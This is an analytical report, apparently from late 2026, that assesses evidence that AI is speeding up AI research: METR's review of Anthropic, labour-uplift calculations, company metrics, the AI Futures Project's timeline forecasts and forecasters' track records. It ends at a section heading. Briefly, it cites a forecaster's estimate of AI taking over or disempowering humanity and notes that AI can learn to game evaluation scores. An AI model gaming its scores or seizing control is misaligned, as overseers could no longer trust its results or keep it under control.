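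Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make the assessment harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Publishing them would not have settled everything, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI differently. The public version called it significant but less than twofold. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements, according to Benzinga (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible.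 From data in that version, METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the benchmark trend, so a company that wants a warning at "twice as fast" should probably act well before its best estimate reaches two.

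### Why well-specified tasks may mislead

METR's doubling applies to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. These include making a program run faster without changing its output, but not deciding whether the program is worth having. AI learns fastest on well-specified tasks, so progress should speed up there first.

METR is unsure how closely these scores track wider real-world ability. AI progress might not have sped up at all on less defined work, such as a lawyer working out what a client wants or a manager choosing between two vague plans. AI may also be improving just as fast at that kind of work in ways the benchmarks don't measure. The assessment is therefore good evidence that AI is getting closer to being able to do the well-defined parts of knowledge work sooner than the old trend implied. It offers little evidence about the other parts,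 which may determine when AI can do whole jobs.

### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that the "labour uplift" (how many times more research work staff get done with AI) is perhaps ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

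The calculation uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Suppose each normally triples in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means getting two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of the growth instead of half, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because it is uncertain how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

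This step is sound if METR's central estimate is right. If we instead use the figure of 1.4 for all developers' models and attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI, the same arithmetic implies that AI makes algorithms improve only about 1.5 or 1.6 times as fast.

Labour is also only one input into better algorithms. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Other assumptions give very different answers.

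| Assumption about research | Labour needed to improve algorithms 2 times as fast | Labour needed for 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and experiment compute matter equally (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| Labour matters slightly more (exponent of 0.55) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Compute matters twice as much as labour | 8 times | 27 times |
| Both matter equally, and experiment compute rises above trend as much as labour does | 2 times | 3 times |
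| Labour is a poor substitute for compute (elasticity of 0.5) | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Cotra's assumption is a reasonable middle choice. But if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute rose along with labour, the fourth row is more accurate and the uplift could be quite modest.

Finally, Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this. Now the company is using up ideas too fast for hiring to keep up, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate of the required uplift from 4 to 9 times to about 10 times.

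The size of this last correction depends on how long AI has been speeding up research. Suppose algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year, and AI has made them improve 2.5 times as fast for six months. They would now be about 2.3 times as efficient as the old trend predicts. Using the central historical estimate for language models (a λ/β of 1.89, with λ set to 1), keeping up that pace would take about 1.55 times as much research input as it did at the start. Research input grows only with the square root of labour, so this would require 2.4 times as much labour, and the uplift must have risen from about 6 to about 15. After a full year it would have to be about 36. An uplift of ten is therefore plausible if AI's large contribution is only a few months old, but probably too low if it began in late 2025.

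Cotra finds some support in the views of Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. But they were answering informal Slack polls by voting with emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. METR (2026) also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff meant little because of the small sample, the framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity.

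People may also mean different things by "12 times faster". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out a strict test. AI gives a fourfold uplift if the company would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance and have its technical employees work four hours for every hour that passes, including time for meetings, reading and thinking. Someone who writes code 12 times faster but spends half the day in meetings has an uplift of less than two by this test, unless AI also shortens the meetings. Cotra uses this strict meaning, and compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world.

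A tenfold uplift would be important if true. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that when Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, a self-sustaining loop would have needed roughly a tenfold one. The required gain is now higher because Anthropic's models have improved since then, so even Cotra's figure does not establish that the loop can sustain itself. Davidson thinks both outcomes are still possible. After the assessment, he believes that better AI adds much more research labour than he had thought, but he changed his mind less about whether extra labour without extra compute keeps producing better AI.

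### What the companies count

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measures of how much research their AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the figure was 23% in March, and that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

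These averages cover many kinds of work, so they can rise without any improvement in AI. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If a tenth of the tasks researchers delegate are easy, the average is 26%. If researchers learn to delegate more easy tasks, until these make up half the total, the average rises to 50%. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the increase.

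The measure is still useful because it comes from real work instead of a benchmark. It should keep rising on longer tasks before AI takes over research projects. But researchers only delegate what they think an agent might manage, so the 46% leaves out the work they keep for themselves, which is probably what would delay a take-off.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. A team of ten that lost four people would break even if agents made the other six about 1.7 times as productive, which is far below the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's polls. People may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, which would make 1.7 too low, but the gap is big enough to cast doubt on any uplift estimate based on asking staff. OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average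 of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, so most of those agent workdays presumably replaced much less than a day of human work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they take people, and relies partly on Claude's ratings of its own contribution.

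Even if the 26% is accurate, it implies a fairly small speed-up. If every task is necessary, AI that did its 26% instantly would let people finish at most about 1.35 times as much research. Tadepalli's more generous assumption about weak links raises the limit to about 2.2 times. A tenfold uplift would have to come mostly from AI helping with the tasks that people still lead, which Anthropic's measure does not count. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the 26% itself. If it continued, the limits on the speed-up would soon be far higher, but the tasks Claude leads now are presumably the easiest to hand over.

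OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but not reliably. A month later, OpenAI's agents still failed at about two thirds of the delegated tasks of four to eight hours. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

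That division of labour may be starting to change. In the interviews OpenAI published in November, researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key pretraining insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is weak evidence, because it concerns the development of one model and "helped" could mean many things. But if AI is beginning to supply good research ideas, it is making progress on the part of the job that was supposed to be hardest to automate, and neither company's percentage would clearly reflect that progress.

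## How did modellers and individual forecasters reach their estimates?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group published this forecast on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, and names that assessment as its biggest single source of evidence. For comparison, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave about a 20% chance that AI would outperform most professionals in every office occupation by 2039.

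The forecast uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good at AI research that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most knowledge work doesn't require that level of ability, because few knowledge workers are top experts in their field, so AI that could do most of their work would probably exist somewhat earlier than TED-AI.

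All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The project's main tool is the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI improves until it can do all of an AI company's coding. In the second, its "research taste" improves until it matches the best human researcher's, which makes it a SAR. Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the third stage, the SAR does the research that leads to TED-AI and then to superintelligence.

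The model treats coding and taste separately because they speed up research in different ways. Faster coding lets a company prepare more experiments, but the company soon lacks the computing power to run them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it still helps when computing power is fixed. The fastest simulated take-offs usually happen when taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, better taste alone could sustain an acceleration in 38% of simulations. In the median case it could not, and each doubling of AI's contribution would have taken 20% longer than the last.

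Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. The modellers therefore give each input a range and run the model many times, drawing new values for every run (a Monte Carlo simulation). They base some of the ranges on data, but admit that the rest are intuitive guesses.

Modellers then adjust their results by judgement. In December, Lifland's simulations gave a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy. Lifland raised the chance of it taking less than a year only slightly, from 26% to 30%. Lifland also moved the expected date of fully automated coding later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

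Forecasters also use judgement to choose their models' inputs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was new data showing that METR's time horizons were growing faster. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, who now thought AI would need a time horizon of one year, rather than three, to automate coding. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change of opinion alone brings the date forward by about six months.

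### Keeping only the futures that match

METR's central estimates for Anthropic are that progress is twice as fast and that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration. These estimates imply that progress would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

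To account for the surprise, they kept the model and its ranges but discarded the simulated futures that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the remaining futures, the median date for a SAR was February 2027, three months after they published the forecast.

An invented set of 1,000 simulated futures shows how this kind of filter works:

| Type of future | SAR arrives | Futures before filtering | Futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up |
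|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2027 | 100 | 30 |
| Middle | 2029 | 500 | 9 |
| Slow | 2033 | 400 | 1 |
| All | | 1,000 | 40 |

The median date is 2029 before filtering. After filtering, 30 of the 40 remaining futures are fast ones, so the median moves to 2027. This is the correct way to learn from the 1.7-fold speed-up if that speed-up is certain and the model is sound.

However, suppose there is a 10% chance that an assessment would report a 1.7-fold speed-up when the true figure was much lower. The same report would then have appeared in 96 of the 960 discarded futures, and the forecaster should put those back. Of the resulting 136 futures, 37 are fast. That is 27%, still up from 10% before the report, but the median returns to 2029. Even a false-alarm rate of 2.5% would be enough to move the median out of 2027.

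Such an error is quite possible here. If the acceleration were 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance may also mean that the model is wrong. Filtering can't correct that, because it keeps the equations and only selects the inputs that fit. It will tend to select inputs that make AI very good at speeding up research, and those same inputs make the later take-off faster. For example, in the earlier December simulations, the feedback loop was at least as strong as in the project's previous, more aggressive model in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs in which AI became a superhuman coder in 2027. If Anthropic's progress sped up for some reason that the model leaves out, the filter would still favour futures with a strong loop. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their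 model had given the result such a low chance, but reached no strong conclusions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is too high. Experiment compute is one alternative cause. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling the usual amount could make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also calculates that for AI labour alone to speed up progress about 1.6 times, each researcher would have to work about seven times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, that is equivalent to having roughly fifty times as many researchers, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If so, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI.

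In OpenAI's survey of its own staff, the equivalent figure was only 40%. Tadepalli calculates that this makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, but accepts that the true figure is probably higher. The survey compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, so it left out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less than Anthropic's. But the 98% is a good reason to doubt the higher estimates, and a filter set at 1.2 instead of 1.7 would probably have kept far more ordinary futures.

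Davidson points out that some evidence remains even if AI's role is in doubt. Progress did speed up, so if AI labour contributed little, something else must have a stronger effect than expected. For example, a given research effort may produce more progress than expected, which would also be a reason to expect faster progress. Extra experiment compute is a less worrying explanation, because a company can't keep adding it faster than it can get chips.

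### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues also estimated the date of a SAR in several simpler ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
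| Extend staff's own estimates of how much more work AI lets them do | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that the software feedback loop can sustain itself | During 2027 |
| Filter the full model for a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates in the first row differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty about the inputs. Those in the third row differ because they are based on different histories of the speed-up. The December date comes from accepting staff's reports of how much AI has helped them. The July date comes from assuming that AI made no meaningful difference until a year ago, so its whole contribution has grown since then.

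The filtered model's date is at least five months earlier than most of the others for two reasons. In its median surviving future, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is a higher starting point than the straight-line method usually uses. The full model also allows for AI speeding up research further between now and the SAR, which most of the simple methods leave out.

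The filtered date of February 2027 moves later when the modellers also require that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but the rise was even faster in most of the futures that passed the first filter. The February 2027 date therefore depends partly on futures that reached 1.7 in November by a path that Anthropic probably did not follow.

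The simpler results are a better guide than the filtered one because they don't depend on a small, extreme part of the model's range. They also agree fairly well, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of them rely on recent data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the company had an unusually good year, those results give dates that are too early. But if AI continues to speed up research, the methods that leave this out will give dates that are too late.

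### From AI research to all white-collar work

A SAR only has to be superhuman at one occupation, so a forecast for TED-AI must also estimate the time from a SAR to TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project expects to be very short. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. If TED-AI can only follow a SAR, the forecaster must think that a SAR arriving in 2027 has about a 71% chance (0.5/0.7) of leading to TED-AI by the end of that year. If the SAR is equally likely to arrive in any month of 2027, TED-AI would have an average of only six months to follow.

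The least well-supported part of the forecast is the step from AI research to general abilities, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* itself describes as very rough. Tadepalli adds that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect AI to take a long time to automate most knowledge work accept that it may soon do AI research, but think a lack of data from other fields will hold it back elsewhere. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that, and Tadepalli is right that the new forecast depends on whether the lack of data will hold AI back.

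*AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) shows how much the date can depend on one assumption of this kind. Bodkin's variant of the model divides research taste into two skills. The first, "transfer", is judging which improvements found in small experiments will also work in large models. AI can practise this because the large training run eventually shows whether the judgement was right. The second, "validity", is judging whether a better score means the model is more useful in practice. This is much harder to practise because AI can learn to game a score, and it may take real use to find out whether the model has become more useful.

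The AI Futures Project assumes that AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. After one such year, an AI that started level with the median human researcher would be about as good as the best of 740 researchers. Bodkin keeps this rate for transfer but lowers it to half a standard deviation for validity. At the lower rate, the same AI would be better than only 69% of researchers after the same amount of progress. With Bodkin's two rates, TED-AI arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 when both are set to three standard deviations.

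Making one skill improve six times more slowly therefore delays TED-AI by twenty months. Gains in the other parts of research limit the delay because they keep speeding up progress, so a year of progress at the 2025 pace soon takes much less than a year. The slower rate is only a guess, but some evidence supports the general idea. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI remained weaker at judgement than at coding in METR's latest tests, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

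Even Bodkin's slower date is about two decades earlier than the LEAP experts' median date for AI that outperforms professionals in every office occupation. That gap is too large for a single pessimistic input to explain. The experts probably doubt an assumption in both versions of the model, such as that automating AI research soon leads to AI that can do everything else.

### The assumption that nobody slows down

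The AI Futures Project's forecast for a SAR assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the TED-AI forecast must assume the same because TED-AI comes later. The 35% to 65% is therefore an estimate of the chance that TED-AI will exist before 2028 if there is no such slowdown, rather than the overall chance.

The possibility of a slowdown could make a large difference to a forecast. If a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance before 2028 without a slowdown, and gives a 30% chance to a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, provided the slowdown is equally likely in every future. But a slowdown is more likely if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. If its chance is 50% in the futures that would otherwise contain TED-AI and 10% in the rest, the average is still 30%, but the overall chance of TED-AI falls to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

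The forecasters also hope to influence the outcome. Lifland and colleagues argue that their results make it urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, because companies are not on track to make a SAR safe. If development slows in response, TED-AI will arrive later than they predicted. That delay won't show that their forecast of what was technically possible was wrong, though nobody may ever find out whether it was right.

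### What individual forecasters expect

Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic definition of take-off in 2018 and now heads the Alignment Research Center, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three "if we do not slow" (interview with Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. His main reason is that automated AI research could set off a rapid intelligence explosion. He also argues that an AI could become this capable even if it were trained entirely inside a data centre, without experience of the outside world.

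Christiano separately put the chance of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year at about 10%. He said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that slowed them down much. The 10% therefore allows for people reacting in time, while the one-in-three estimate is the chance that superintelligence exists at all if nobody slows down.

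Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert in the next three years, to November 2029. Patel summarises this as around 20% before 2029, but Erdil's chance for that earlier deadline may be a little lower than 20%. His median date for full automation is 2040.

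Erdil's doubts are mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which a software feedback loop improves AI by many orders of magnitude while the supply of computing power and real-world data stays fixed. This might produce ten years of progress in about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, which is reasonable given how widely estimates of the loop's strength vary. He still expects fast progress. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

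In the same debate, Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by Erdil's deadline at over 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, although it might take until 2028 or 2029. He then expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and limitations such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly. Each of these steps has to be quite likely for the overall chance to exceed 50%. For example, an 80% chance that AI research is automated in time and a 65% chance that this leads quickly to superintelligence would give 52%.

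Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the AI Futures Project slightly too confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He argues that past data are noisy and that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date. He also thinks many people reacted too strongly to METR's report because they had ignored earlier signs, including what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own progress.

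Patel changed his mind the most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. He expects it to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. His reasons include AI's rapid progress in mathematics, METR's findings at Anthropic, and his view that much of AI research is easy to check.

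| Forecaster | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | During 2027 | Likely, if nobody slows down substantially |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35% to 65%, on the same assumption |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | During 2027 | Somewhat below 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | November 2027 | About 33%, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | Over 50%, if companies do not slow down substantially |
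| Erdil | Same | Before 2029 | Around 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expects it |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |

### Which disagreements are real?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the facts, since Erdil gave a 20% probability and Kokotajlo 50% for the same event by the same date. Patel notes that both consider the gap fairly small. Odds of one to four would have to become even odds, so Erdil would reach 50% after seeing evidence four times as likely if an intelligence explosion were coming as if it weren't. Reliable data showing that research keeps accelerating without extra computing power might be enough.

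Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project also mean the same thing by a SAR. Their estimates are on either side of 50% but may be only a few percentage points apart, so a headline saying that one expects a SAR in 2027 and the other doesn't would greatly exaggerate their disagreement.

Christiano's one-in-three chance may not conflict with the AI Futures Project's forecast. It is close to the bottom of the project's range for TED-AI, but his deadline is about six weeks earlier and his forecast is for superintelligence, which is a higher threshold than TED-AI. Similarly, Patel's date of 2030 is compatible with a substantial chance that Kokotajlo is right about 2028.

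Patel's date of 2030 and Erdil's of 2040 differ partly because they are for different events. Erdil's is for full automation, which presumably includes physical work and so would require robots and factories as well as capable AI. But Erdil also gives only a small chance to the fast software loop that Patel's date depends on, so they would probably still disagree about knowledge work alone.

The most important factual dispute for knowledge work is how quickly TED-AI would follow a SAR. Mowshowitz expects it to follow quickly, and so do Patel and Kokotajlo in slightly different terms. Tadepalli finds it plausible that work with no clear measure of success will hold AI back, but has not settled on a view. Two people could agree that AI research will be automated in 2027 and still disagree by many years about when AI will be able to do the work of lawyers and managers.

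The forecasts that changed in November are not fully independent. The AI Futures Project, Patel and Davidson all changed their views partly because of METR's assessment of one company. If that assessment proves too high, several of these forecasts should move back together.

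## How well have these forecasters predicted AI so far?

Expert panels and superforecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. Advocates of a fast take-off have come closer, though they have often expected advances too soon. Predictions of AI's economic effects have a more mixed record, and few of those whose dates have passed were about the automation of whole jobs.

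### Expert panels and superforecasters

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest to predict AI's best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Sarma and colleagues report that actual performance on such tests fell in "the far right tail" of the forecasts, so people had considered results that high barely possible. They add that superforecasters missed by the widest margin, and went on underestimating progress in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. (*The AI Risk Spectrum* has it the other way round, with experts doing worse than the forecasters.)

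A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on global threats such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what AI achieved by mid-2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
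|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise is weak evidence against a forecaster, since events with a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven, but four in the same direction are much stronger evidence. The four results were not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and that raised every score. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 under the experts', making the results 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. Treating the four results as a single event, with each group's average probability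 (9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts), makes them only 2.5 times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

Even that advantage may come partly from specialists' usual optimism about their own field. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, and there it made their forecasts less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

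LEAP's experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress so far. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. AI did so in 2026. The experts had thought this more likely than not, so their mistake was about timing. Spread evenly over the period, 60% comes to about 4% a year, and well under 10% by the end of 2026. Doubt was common. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems.

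In April 2026 LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, by the end of the year. The best result then was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

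The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied a doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019. But AI's 50% time horizon had been doubling about every three months since 2024, and at that pace the 80% horizon would have reached about 11 hours by December. The experts seem to have trusted the long trend over the recent one. That was defensible, but it made almost no allowance for a single strong model exceeding their forecast.

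### People who follow AI closely

Forecasters with a strong interest in AI did better on a survey about 2025. The website AI Digest recruited 421 of them, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

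| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
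| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters had an easier job than those of 2022 because they were looking only a year ahead. Some also had more recent information. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) notes that, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Still, their benchmark forecasts were good, though too high in one case.

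They did much worse on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but tripling was at the high end of the growth respondents expected, and Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421, made the same two mistakes. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. So in 2025 even enthusiasts underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

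### AI 2027 and its moving dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

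The 65% figure weights each category equally. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a median of 84%, but nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. In August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The group had by then removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so this range is not strictly comparable with the 65%. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right about Anthropic, AI was speeding up progress by as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

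The forecasters' dates moved a great deal. The table shows the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing. It is based on the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and, for the last row, on the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
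|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Late 2022 (Kokotajlo), July 2022 (Lifland) | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The group's forecast for TED-AI (its definition of AGI) moved earlier again in November, but that forecast assumed no deliberate slowdown. The group had not made that assumption clear before August, so part of the latest change may come from a change in the question.

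Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about four and a half years away in late 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026. Some movement in the median date is normal, because a forecaster who gives AGI a chance of arriving in each year has to move the median later whenever a year passes without it. But the date moved by more than three years, so Kokotajlo had also been too optimistic about the speed of progress.

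Lifland at first made the opposite mistake, probably reacting too little to each piece of news. Between 2021 and April 2025 he changed his median five times, each time to an earlier date. Forecasters who take full account of the evidence shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way only one time in sixteen.

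Some newspapers made the changes to forecasts in 2025 look larger than they were. The articles compared 2027, which had been the forecasters' most likely single year for AGI, with later medians. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year and still have a later median, because the many less likely years after it can together hold more than half the probability.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident because three ways of estimating when AI would automate coding had given nearly the same date. Three months later, METR reported a speed-up that was very unlikely in his version of the model. All three estimates relied on the rest of the same model, so an error there could have made them all wrong.

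### Company leaders

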